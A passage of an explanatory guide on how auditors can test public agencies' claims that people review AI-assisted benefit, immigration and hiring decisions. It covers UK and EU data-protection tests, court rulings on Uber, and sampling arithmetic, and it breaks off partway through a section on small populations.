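# How auditors can verify claims of human review in AI-assisted public services

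## What does a claim of human review say?

Public bodies in many countries use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who receives a benefit, which treatments a public insurer pays for, who gets a visa and whom investigators look at. The EDPS (2025), the data-protection supervisor for the European Union's own institutions, says that organisations increasingly rely on automated decision-making for matters such as eligibility for social benefits and medical diagnosis. Agencies that use such systems often make a review claim, which is a statement that people review some or all of the agency's AI-assisted decisions. A review claim reassures applicants and can affect which rules the agency has to follow.

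An auditor who tests a claim of human review may work for a national audit office, an inspector general, a regulator or a research group. Before sampling cases, the auditor has to work out which decisions the agency has promised a person will review, when, and with what power to change them.

### How an AI-assisted decision is made

For example, a woman might apply for a disability benefit by sending in a form and medical evidence. Software reads the file and produces a score, a summary of the evidence or a draft decision. A routing rule then sends the case either straight to a decision or to a caseworker, who opens it and accepts the output, changes it or asks for more evidence. The agency sends her a notice and the decision takes effect. If she disagrees, she can appeal, and somebody then looks at the case, which may be the first time anyone has.

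Public services differ in where they involve a person. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), by the director of the US government's personnel agency, the Office of Personnel Management, describes an arrangement for civil service hiring in which AI finds and summarises an applicant's documents, and an official then reads the underlying record and decides. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) has automated some renewals of Jobseeker Support, an unemployment benefit, for people who meet all the criteria and whose cases raise no issues.

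An auditor counts review events. A review event is one occasion on which an identified person examines one case before the decision takes effect and has the power to change that decision. An appeal normally comes too late to count as a review event, and so does even a thorough quality check three weeks after the notice went out.

### The common claims

The broadest claim of human review is that people decide, or review, every case. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) makes such a claim about a test it was running in November 2026, in which an AI model helps select claims for review. The claims are for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports the department's statement that the model will only help to select cases and that staff will make all decisions. The selected claimants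 go through a Targeted Case Review, which checks the claimant rather than the model. *Targeted Case Review*, by the Welfare Benefits Unit, explains it as a check on whether people are getting the correct amount.

The DWP's statement is strongest on the decision about the award. It is weaker on selection, meaning whether a member of staff weighs each of the model's suggestions and whether anyone looks at the claims it does not suggest. Being selected can burden a claimant even if the award never changes, and IBTimes UK mentions stress for claimants among the concerns about the test.

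Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked the DWP how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, and with what results. The DWP's reply of 22 October, a month before the November statement, appears in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). It said that the department does not use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, and it gave no referral figures. The word "directly" matters because a model could suggest a claim for a Targeted Case Review, and the member of staff who carries out the review could then refer it to fraud investigators. Both the October answer and the November statement would still be true in that case, so an audit would have to check whether any claim has taken that route.

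Many agencies promise human review of only some decisions. Some promise that a person will review every refusal, on the reasoning that a wrong approval rarely hurts the applicant. Medicare, the American health programme, makes a promise of this type for its WISeR pilot. But an applicant also loses out when an approval is for too low an amount, and a caseworker who reviews only refusals will never see that error.

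Other agencies review a sample. In a memo on hiring, Kupor asks agencies to verify the accuracy of AI summaries through sampling and quality assurance, especially for determinations that would remove an applicant from consideration. This sampling supplements an official's own reading of each file. An agency that relies on sampling alone can truthfully say that people check its AI even if no one opens most applicants' files.

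The meaning of a claim that staff review only flagged cases depends on the rule that flags them. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight setups of one language model, GPT-4o, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. The setups were almost equally accurate, at 68.2% to 70.3%. But when the same rule referred any answer with a score below 0.99 to a person, the share referred ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. Part of that spread comes from how the experiment extracted the score, which in some setups could come from a point before the model had reached its final answer, and no person reviewed the referred answers. Even so, two agencies could make the same claim, using the same model and threshold, while one sends its staff more than forty times the share of cases that the other does.

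The narrowest common claim covers only the cases that people appeal. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires American agencies to give people affected by certain AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency can keep such a promise without anyone reviewing the case of an applicant who accepts a wrong refusal or never learns how to contest it.

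### Why an agency may overstate review

The same OMB memo gives agencies a motive to claim human review. It sets extra duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency with a high-impact tool must test it before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train its operators and offer appeals. It must stop using a tool that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer waives the requirement. But if a person makes the real decision, the agency can argue that the AI's output is not a principal basis for it and that the extra duties therefore do not apply.

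The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has often used this argument. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active uses that DHS classed as high-impact and 108 that it did not in the list of AI uses the department published in January 2026. DHS put a further 46 in a separate category because the OMB rules presume them to be high-impact but the department had determined that they were not. For most of the 46, its reason was that the tool merely supports a decision. The department's own chief AI officer makes these determinations, according to the glossary on DHS AI Explorer, a website for browsing the list.

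One of the 46 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that uses language models to pull addresses out of criminal records and warrants. Immigration officers use the results as leads. The department argues in its inventory entry, DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, that the output is only tidied address data. It says officers "review and validate the AI-driven outputs before determining actions", and that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation in which people also check the sources.

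Froude (2026), a research analyst at the legal organisation Democracy Forward, calls this kind of defence a fallacy in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*. She argues that an official cannot unsee an AI output, so it becomes part of the basis for whatever the official does next. Her clearest example is a surveillance tower that detects people in camera images and alerts border agents. DHS says that the tower merely alerts agents to things it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. Even an agent who looks at every alert cannot review what the tower does not flag. The same problem applies to benefit claims that the DWP's model does not flag.

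The argument predates the current administration. Early in 2025, Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* examined how DHS classified its AI tools under the previous rules, which also used "a principal basis" as the test. It concluded that in many cases DHS appeared to treat a tool as harmless to rights if a person reviewed the output. It also pointed out that "a" principal basis need only be an important factor in a decision, and that a decision can have several.

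Official guidance partly supports both sides. OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so a mention of review does not settle whether it is. Kupor says the same about hiring and adds that an agency must treat a tool as high-impact where officials merely ratify its outputs. But he also says that a tool is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying record. By that reasoning, DHS is right that ELITE is not high-impact if officers check the addresses against the source documents, but not if they just pass the leads along. The entry does not report how many leads were checked, corrected or rejected.

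This shows what an agency gains when others accept its word, though it doesn't prove that DHS has overstated anything. In a July 2026 update, US Customs and Border Protection, a part of DHS, moved an identity app for travellers out of the high-impact class. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that the agency gave no justification and erased previously published risk-management details. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

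An agency that bought an AI tool to save time also has reason to keep the checking short and still call it review. In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins, who works in the British public sector, imagines a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but whose output takes an experienced member of staff fifteen minutes to check. Hopkins remarks that this moves the work rather than removing it.

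### The review rate

The review rate is the number of decisions that received human review divided by the number that should have. Both numbers depend on choices about what to count, as the example of a fictional agency shows.

The agency pays a benefit and uses AI to assess applications. It refuses 40,000 applications a month with the AI's help and says that a caseworker reviews every refusal. It employs 12 caseworkers, so each would have to review about 3,333 refusals a month, or some 160 every working day. Its online case register lists 36,000 of the refusals. The other 4,000 are elsewhere, perhaps in paper files or an older system.

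Suppose in one month the register contains a review entry for 34,200 refusals. Staff made 5,400 of those entries after the notice went out and the refusal took effect, which leaves 28,800. Another 3,600 show a shared team login and no caseworker's name, which leaves 25,200.

| What the auditor accepts as a review | Refusals | Share of the 36,000 on the register | Share of all 40,000, if nobody reviewed the unlisted ones |
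|---|---|---|---|
| Any review entry | 34,200 | 95% | 85.5% |
| An entry made before the refusal took effect | 28,800 | 80% | 72% |
| An entry made in time by a named caseworker | 25,200 | 70% | 63% |

The agency could publish a rate of 95% and an auditor 63% from the same records, with neither making an arithmetical mistake. The right denominator for this agency's claim is 40,000, because the promise covered every refusal, including those missing from the register. The decision population is all the decisions that a claim covers, whether or not the agency's system lists them. The 63% is a minimum, because it counts none of the 4,000 unlisted refusals as reviewed. If named caseworkers reviewed all of them in time, the rate would be 73%. Until someone finds those files, the rate is known only to lie between 63% and 73%.

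The auditor should check the time limit as carefully as the denominator. Some of the 5,400 late entries may record careful reviews that led to corrections, but those applicants had already lost the benefit when the caseworker opened the file. Agencies can also divide the reviews completed in a month by that month's refusals, even when some of the reviews are of earlier refusals. If caseworkers clear a backlog and complete 41,000 reviews in a month with 40,000 refusals, the result is 102.5%, which isn't the review rate for any group of applicants. The auditor should follow one month's refusals through to their reviews, and count each refusal once even if two people looked at it.

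### Four questions about a single review

The value of a review rate depends on the quality of the reviews it counts. For any one refusal, the auditor may ask whether the agency recorded a review, whether the review happened, whether it could have changed the outcome, and whether it was careful. A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next.

Whether a record exists is the easiest question to settle, and agencies tend to answer it when someone has asked one of the others. An entry in the fictional agency's register proves only that a person or software made an entry. A caseworker may have clicked through a list without opening a file. Caseworkers also sometimes read a paper file carefully and write a note in the margin, but leave the register blank.

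A review can happen without affecting the result. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented legal authorities in an AI-written draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The uncorrected draft went to the court anyway, because nothing ensured that the corrected version was the one filed. The same thing happens in a benefits agency if the system sends the notice before the caseworker has finished the review, or if caseworkers need a supervisor's permission to change the AI's answer and rarely get it.

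Care is the hardest to judge, because the register can show the same entry for a caseworker who read the whole file and one who read nothing. Kupor offers one usable sign that care was lacking. If an official's written reasons merely restate the AI's, without independent verification against the application, then the AI has supplied the justification for the decision. Agreement alone doesn't show a lack of care, since a caseworker may have read the whole file and found the output correct. How much care a reviewer owes the applicant depends partly on the law, and legal systems set different standards.

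## What counts as a human review in law and official guidance?

Data-protection law in Britain and the European Union contains the most detailed tests for what counts as a human review. Both treat important decisions differently when software makes them without meaningful human involvement, so regulators and courts have had to work out what "meaningful" means. Rules about AI itself give an auditor less to check in a single case.

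### The British test

The UK GDPR, Britain's main data-protection law, used to prohibit most fully automated decisions that seriously affected someone. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the prohibition with Articles 22A to 22D, which permit many such decisions with safeguards. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. An auditor whose sample runs from January to March 2026 therefore has to apply the old law to decisions made before 5 February and the new law to the rest.

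Under Article 22A, a decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, as refusing a benefit or a visa does. It is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Under Article 22C, the organisation must tell the person about the decision, hear their side, provide human intervention if they ask for it and let them contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so the test could change without a new Act.

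Under these articles, an agency's legal duties depend on whether its claim of human review is true. In the earlier example of the woman who applied for a disability benefit, the Article 22C safeguards do not apply if a caseworker was meaningfully involved in refusing her. If the caseworker only clicked through, the agency owed her those safeguards and may well not have provided them. It would also have needed her explicit consent or one of a few other narrow legal grounds, because the decision drew on medical evidence.

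Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), set out its reading of the test on 31 March 2026 in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ADM is automated decision-making). Under its five criteria, the person involved should review the decision when the review can affect the outcome, be able to influence the outcome, have the discretion and authority to alter it, have suitable training, and take the relevant data into account.

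Timing is the easiest of these to test. The person has to act before the organisation applies the decision and while a change is still possible. The fictional agency's 5,400 late register entries would all fail this test. The ICO also rules out the system's designers, since they did their work long before any particular case, and staff who only enter the data the system evaluates.

An auditor can test whether a caseworker had the authority to change the software's answer by checking what the caseworker's user account allowed on the day of the decision. If the software had no working way to change the answer, or the agency's rules forbade changing it, the review could not have been meaningful, however carefully the caseworker read the file.

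The ICO expects reviewers to be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. A course certificate is weak evidence of that understanding. An auditor would get better evidence by showing a reviewer a score from a real case and asking what it measures and what it leaves out.

The last criterion depends partly on what the agency lets the reviewer see. A caseworker who can see a risk score but not the medical report cannot take the report into account. The ICO warns that profiling, the automated evaluation of a person from her data, is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the result.

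The ICO wants the reviewer to apply the criteria to every decision. It says ad hoc spot checks are not sufficient, because the decisions that nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. It also tells organisations to record how the person was involved. In one of its examples of meaningful involvement, a manager reviews clocking-in data that a system has flagged, then decides whether to warn an employee for lateness. In an example without it, a bank's software sets credit limits and nobody looks at a case unless the customer challenges the outcome.

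Some automated steps fall outside the articles because the ICO does not regard them as decisions by the system. When a shop accepts only certain payment cards, the shop has made the decision and its software applies the rule. Software that returns unsigned benefit forms is probably also just applying a rule. But the ICO does consider software to be making a decision when it uses profiling to work out whether someone is entitled to a benefit and how much they should get.

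The ICO (2026) still lists the guidance as a draft, although the consultation closed on 29 May. The regulator says in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that it will withdraw the previous guidance once it has finalised the new version, and will also develop a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Until then, an auditor can cite the five criteria as the regulator's reading of the law, though the final text or a court could depart from them.

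### When checking a sample is enough

Oregon's state government takes a looser approach for some work. Under its *Human in the loop documentation* (16 June 2026), the requirement for human review is met when a responsible person confirms that an output is correct, appropriate for use and something they will stand behind. The state asks for a review log only where an agency considers one appropriate. In many cases an existing step, such as signing a document or closing a ticket, is enough.

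Oregon accepts that "sampling may constitute sufficient human review" for repetitive processes, such as optical character recognition, which turns images of text into text that a computer can process. The sentence appears under a low-risk example, meaning internal work that does not affect anyone's rights, and the state requires more detailed review arrangements for higher-risk uses. Oregon therefore hasn't said that an agency may review only a sample of its benefit refusals.

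The same practice can make a review claim true under Oregon's rule and false under the ICO's. Suppose an agency scans 10,000 paper benefit forms a month and staff compare 500 of the scans with the originals. If the agency says that people review its scanning by sampling, and its procedures call for 500 checks, the claim is true and the review rate is 100% (500 of 500). But suppose the scanned income figures go straight into software that sets each award, and the agency says that a person reviews its decisions. Under the ICO's reading, at least 9,500 of the 10,000 decisions had no meaningful human involvement, so the review rate is at most 5%.

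A clerk who checks that the software read "£1,450" correctly has reviewed the scan but may never have seen the award, so the number of awards reviewed by a person may even be zero. The auditor has to ask what the person reviewed as well as how often. The agency also has to ask whether the scanning was ever low-risk, since a misread income figure can cause someone to lose a benefit.

### When the score is the decision

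In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). European regulators decided in 2017 that Article 22 also covers decisions with only token human involvement, so it still applies when an official approves every score without weighing it.

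The Court of Justice of the European Union widened the article's reach on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA scored how likely people were to repay, and banks used the scores to decide on loans. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would have had little protection during scoring, the most important step, because the bank often could not explain the score and the bureau could deny having made a decision.

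In many public services, one department or a contractor calculates a fraud score, and a caseworker elsewhere signs the refusal. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the signature is not enough to show that a person made the decision, so the auditor has to find out how much the caseworker relied on the score.

To test how strongly caseworkers rely on the system, an auditor can compare applicants just above and just below the score that triggers an alert, whose files should be much alike. If caseworkers refuse 20% of those just below the line and 90% of those just above it, the alert is probably determining the result. This comparison is better evidence than a high rate of agreement with the system, which does not settle the question. The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so the auditor should report the figures and leave the legal conclusion to a regulator or court. The American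 question of whether an AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision depends on similar evidence.

### The Uber cases

Lawsuits that drivers brought in Amsterdam against Uber, a private company, show what a court may demand when an organisation says its staff reviewed a decision. Uber had deactivated the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said that software only raised the suspicion and that a specialised team then investigated. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq's summary of the first ruling, Uber explained that two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account. The district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

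The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view on 4 April 2023, when it ruled that Uber had decided three of four drivers' cases by automated processing alone. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the evidence. Uber's internal protocols required employees to examine facts beyond the software's information, but Uber did not explain to the court how the employees had influenced these three decisions. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. It ruled the other way on the fourth driver because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, which made real human intervention plausible.

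The court found that the reviews by Uber's team in Cracow had not been shown to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The translation is by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, one of whose members advised the drivers' lawyer. According to WageIndicator's summary of the case, *April 2023*, the court had neither examples nor a count of cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and then based its decision on the conversation.

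The two courts heard about much the same procedure, but the district court accepted a description of how reviews were supposed to work, while the appeal court wanted to know what had happened to these particular drivers. An auditor should follow the appeal court and treat a procedure manual as a guide to what to look for in the files. The appeal ruling concerned only what Uber had managed to prove, and the Cracow team may have opened files without leaving evidence that reached the court. A good review doesn't always require an interview, but an interview is useful evidence because the person affected can confirm that it took place.

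The appeal court ordered Uber to explain its automated decisions. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the union behind the case, reports that Uber gave two drivers more information about its human review but nothing meaningful about the profiling. In October 2023 the district court held that this did not satisfy the order. Similarly, an agency that is asked about its scoring model does not answer the question by describing what its caseworkers do.

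The Dutch data-protection authority separately fined Uber €824,990,000, as summarised in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published on 8 October 2026. The authority found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low, and had not told drivers enough about this. The case arose from complaints by 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the summary, Uber has stopped the violations. It has appealed, and no court has yet given a final decision.

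The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case with the Dutch authority, describes the problem in *Automated decisions* (2026) as a "complete absence of human intervention". That is a more basic failing than in the 2023 judgment, where Uber had named a team but could not show that the team made a difference to the decisions. Uber disputes the new finding. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling quotes a spokesperson who called the fine disproportionate and said that Uber's policies include human reviews. A policy can include reviews but leave out a class of decisions, such as temporary suspensions, so an auditor would ask which decisions the policy covered at the time.

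### Rules for the AI system

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include assessing whether someone qualifies for essential public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design should also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

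None of this requires a person to review every benefit decision. A system's maker could meet the design duty even if no caseworker ever used the override button. A certificate of compliance with Article 14 therefore helps to show that caseworkers could have changed the outcome, but it is not evidence that they reviewed the decision.

The article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Where the requirement applies, an auditor needs evidence of who the two people were and that each confirmed the match before the organisation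 acted. The auditor should also find out whether the second person could see the first person's answer, because clicking "agree" on a colleague's answer is hardly separate verification.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties begin on 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as benefits and biometrics. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay that could last until December 2027. An auditor should confirm the date in the current consolidated text of the Act before calling a missing feature a breach.

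In the United States, OMB memorandum M-25-21, which defines high-impact AI, requires federal agencies to provide human oversight, intervention and accountability that suit the high-impact use and, where practicable, a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. Agencies had a year from April 2025 to put these practices in place. The memo doesn't define what a reviewer has to read or require a review of each decision, so an agency might comply whether it reviews all its decisions or only a sample.

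An auditor of an American agency therefore has to rely more on the agency's own promises. If the agency has told the public that a clinician or caseworker reviews every refusal, the auditor can test that statement, even though the memo allowed the agency to promise less. The auditor should also ask whether the agency's chief AI officer has waived the oversight duty for the tool.

### Tools described as decision support

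Organisations can misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO published a study of automated recruitment on the same day as its draft guidance. Its main finding was that many employers using these tools "are likely relying on solely automated decisions". They often did not realise this or know that safeguards should have been in place. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to the legal directory Chambers (the law firm A&O Shearman says over 30).

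Another ICO document from the same month, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), is a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects. It notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". The ICO infers that solely automated decisions are rare because many systems keep some human involvement. But the recruitment study suggests that some organisations use such labels where meaningful involvement is missing. The assessment also cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they check automated outputs and only 2% reported no oversight, but nobody had audited these claims.

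Thirty employers are too few to estimate a rate for the whole economy, and company hiring differs from benefits decisions. The ICO also wrote "likely", which is not a finding against any one employer. Still, the study gives an auditor good reason to ignore the label on a tool and test what people did with its output.

### Conditions an auditor can test

The auditor should first write down which rule or promise applies to the decisions in the sample, and then test all the relevant conditions on the same cases. Testing each condition on a different sample can hide how many cases fail at least one. Suppose 90% of cases meet each of five conditions. The share that meets all five could be anywhere from 50%, if a different 10% fails each condition, to 90%, if the same 10% fails every condition.

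| Condition | Where it comes from | Evidence the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Each decision received its own review | ICO draft guidance, or the agency's own promise | A full list of decisions, matched one by one to reviews |
| A sample was enough | State of Oregon, for some repetitive low-risk work | The written sampling rule, the checks completed, and proof that the output did not affect anyone's rights |
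| The review came before the decision took effect | ICO draft guidance | The time of the review and the time the agency applied the decision |
| The reviewer could change the outcome | ICO draft guidance; Article 14 for the system's design | The reviewer's permissions and written authority on that date, and cases in which a reviewer used them |
| The reviewer understood the system | ICO draft guidance | Training content and dates, and the reviewer's own explanation of a real output |
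| The reviewer considered the relevant data | ICO draft guidance | What the reviewer could see and opened, and reasons that refer to facts in the file |
| The reviewer did not simply follow a score | The SCHUFA ruling | Outcomes for similar cases just above and just below the alert threshold |
| The review had a real influence on this case | The Amsterdam appeal ruling on Uber | An account of what the reviewer did in the case, and any contact with the person affected |
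| Two people separately confirmed a biometric match | Article 14, where no exemption applies | Two identities, two confirmations before the action, and what the second person could see |

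## Which decisions should be sampled, and how many?

Most agencies make too many decisions for an auditor to read every file, so most audits rely on a sample. The sample supports a conclusion about the agency only if the auditor draws it from the right list and makes it large enough.

Auditors have little official guidance on which decisions to sample or how many. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, 2025) points out that national audit offices developed their standards without AI in mind, and that the public sector has no standard requirements for AI audits. The arithmetic for choosing a sample size is well established, though. Financial auditors use it to check whether staff approved invoices, and border inspectors use it to look for infested plants in a shipment.

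### Start from decisions

The sampling frame is the list from which an auditor draws cases. An agency may offer its review log, but a refusal that nobody reviewed has no entry there, so the auditor could never draw it. The fictional agency's register contains 34,200 review entries for 40,000 refusals. If the auditor drew 299 of those entries, every one would record a review, and the same would be true if the agency had reviewed only 1,000 refusals. The auditor therefore has to draw from all the refusals and look for a review of each one drawn.

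The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office and the federal inspectors general, makes the same distinction between tests of existence and tests of completeness. To test existence, an auditor starts from a review entry and looks for the case behind it, which checks that the recorded review happened. To test completeness, the auditor starts from a decision and looks for its review, which checks that every decision got one.

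An Australian case shows why the starting point for a sample matters. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who repeatedly miss required tasks, such as appointments. Until April 2022, officials had to reduce or cancel the payments of anyone who persistently missed tasks without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether the penalty suited the person's circumstances. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the computer system had not changed. Once staff recorded a failure without an excuse, the system cancelled the payment immediately, without anyone deciding whether the penalty suited the person's circumstances. This happened to 964 people before the department paused these cancellations in July 2024.

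A member of staff had handled each of those cases and made an entry about the excuse. An auditor who started from these entries would have found a human decision every time, but it was about the excuse, not about stopping the payment. Starting from the stopped payments would have shown that nobody had decided to stop them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also found that quality checks at the two agencies involved had not identified the error. The employment department (DEWR) now says in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* that, once its changes are in place, it will consider each job seeker's circumstances before it reduces or cancels a payment. An auditor can test this new review claim by starting from the reduced or cancelled payments.

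### The completeness test

The agency's list of decisions may have gaps. A completeness test checks the sampling frame against independent records to confirm that it contains every decision it should. GAO tells auditors to test whether a population is complete and valid as part of defining it. For a benefits agency, the most useful records to compare with the case register are the notices the agency sent, the payments it stopped and the AI system's run logs, which record each time the software processed a case.

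The fictional agency's register lists 36,000 of its 40,000 refusals. Suppose the auditor gets a list of the month's refusal notices from the company that prints and posts them, and matches each notice to the register by case number and decision date. Of the 39,100 notices posted, 3,400 do not match a refusal on the register. The auditor then checks the payment system for people whose benefit ended, and the run logs for cases that the software scored. These two sources contain 600 refusals that are neither on the register nor among the notices. Adding the 3,400 and the 600 to the register brings the frame to 40,000.

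The auditor can now draw cases from the 4,000 refusals that the register omitted to find out where the review rate lies between the earlier limits of 63% and 73%. In the comparison, the auditor also found 300 refusals on the register with no posted notice. The agency may have sent those notices electronically. If it did not send them at all, 300 people may not know that they could appeal.

The records have to be independent of the register. If the register's own software generates the letters, every letter will match, so the comparison can't show whether the register is complete. GAO ranks evidence from independent third parties above evidence from inside the organisation, so a list from the postal contractor or the bank is better than a second export from the agency's database. A run log may count a case more than once if the software processed it several times, and it may omit cases that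 staff handled on paper during an outage.

Where the records are on paper, the auditor can test whether the register is complete by checking a random sample of refusals against it. If 10% of refusals are missing from the register, as they are here, the chance that all 59 refusals in a random sample appear on it is only about 0.2%. The auditor can't use any of these comparisons to find people who are absent from every digital record, and needs a different kind of search for them.

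### Decisions under other names

A sampling frame can also omit cases because of what the agency counts as a decision. Suppose the agency asks the woman who applied for a disability benefit to send another medical certificate within 14 days. She doesn't, and on day 15 the software closes her application. She doesn't get the benefit, but her application is listed in the register as "closed, no response" rather than "refused".

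An agency might also call the AI's output a recommendation and give a caseworker 48 hours to object. If nobody opens the case, the recommendation takes effect at the deadline, and the system may record the caseworker's silence as approval. The auditor should count such a case as a decision made without review.

Defining the population by what happened to people is safer than relying on the agency's labels. The auditor can list every event that left someone without a benefit they had or had applied for, then work out which of those events the claim of human review covers. It may not cover some automatic closures, such as those where software only returns unsigned forms.

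The auditor should report such cases separately instead of dropping them. If the fictional agency also closes 2,000 applications a month automatically and nobody looks at them, its combined review rate would be 95.2% (40,000 of 42,000) even if people reviewed all 40,000 of its refusals.

### How many cases test a claim of 100%?

One unreviewed refusal disproves a claim that people review every refusal. The auditor therefore needs a sample large enough that it will probably include one if many refusals went unreviewed.

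Let p be the share of refusals that nobody reviewed. The probability that one random refusal had a review is 1 − p, and the probability that n random refusals all had one is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. Auditors often accept a 5% risk of missing the problem, which they call 95% confidence. That gives the equation (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking the natural logarithm (ln) of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and therefore:

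n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, ln(0.05) is −2.9957 and ln(0.99) is −0.01005, so n is 298.1. The auditor rounds up to 299.

| Unreviewed share the audit should detect | Unreviewed refusals a month, out of 40,000 | Cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 400 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 40 | 2,995 |

The formula doesn't say which row to use. That depends on how much harm an unreviewed decision can do. When GAO auditors test whether transactions comply with a rule, they generally tolerate a failure rate of 5%. The manual's minimum sample is 58 cases if the agency's controls are ineffective, using 95% confidence, and 32 if they are effective, using 80%. (The 58 is a matter of rounding, since it gives 94.9% confidence.)

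A 5% tolerance is lenient for benefit refusals. If the fictional agency failed to review 1,000 refusals a month, or 2.5%, there would still be a 22% chance that a sample of 59 included none of them. An auditor should prefer a sample of 299 where a wrong refusal can cost someone their income.

An auditor needs a large sample only when the claim of human review is true or nearly true. If failures are common, the auditor will find one much sooner. At least 27% of the fictional agency's refusals had no timely review by a named caseworker. At that rate, a random sample of ten cases has a more than 95% chance of including at least one failure.

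### What the result shows

Suppose the auditor checks 299 refusals and finds a review for each. If 1% or more of the agency's refusals had gone unreviewed, the chance of finding no missing reviews in a sample this size would have been less than 5%. The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% went unreviewed. Almost 400 people a month could still have been refused without review. The 95% describes how reliably the method detects a problem of a given size, not the probability that the agency's claim is true.

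No sample can prove that a person reviewed every decision. A review of methods for showing that animals are free of disease, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, explains that certainty would require testing every individual with a perfect test. To be certain about an agency's decisions, auditors would likewise have to check every file with a perfect test.

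An auditor who finds no failures in more than 30 cases can quickly estimate the upper 95% limit on the failure rate by dividing three by the number of cases. For 299 cases, the limit is about 1.0%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure. A statistics note from the University of York uses a stricter convention that allows a 2.5% chance of a sample with no failures, instead of 5%, which raises the limit for 299 cases to about 1.2%. An audit report should say which convention it uses.

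If one of the 299 sampled refusals had no review, the claim that people review every refusal is false. But one failure doesn't show that the problem is widespread. The best estimate of the failure rate is 1 in 299, or about 0.3%, and the upper 95% limit is about 1.6%. In a month with 40,000 refusals, that means about 130 unreviewed refusals, with an upper limit of about 630. The auditor should report both the false claim and the likely size of the problem, because an agency that misses 0.3% of its reviews needs a different remedy from one that misses 30%.

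If an auditor wants to measure the review rate, rather than test a claim of 100%, and doesn't know the rate in advance, assuming 50% gives a cautious sample size (Stevenson, 2021, *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*). The auditor then needs 385 cases to get within five percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence.

### Small populations and the 10% rule

The formula works for large populations, where taking out one case hardly changes the mix of those that remain. In an office with 500 refusals it overstates the number needed. If 5 of the 500 had no review, the probability that a random sample of n cases misses all five is:

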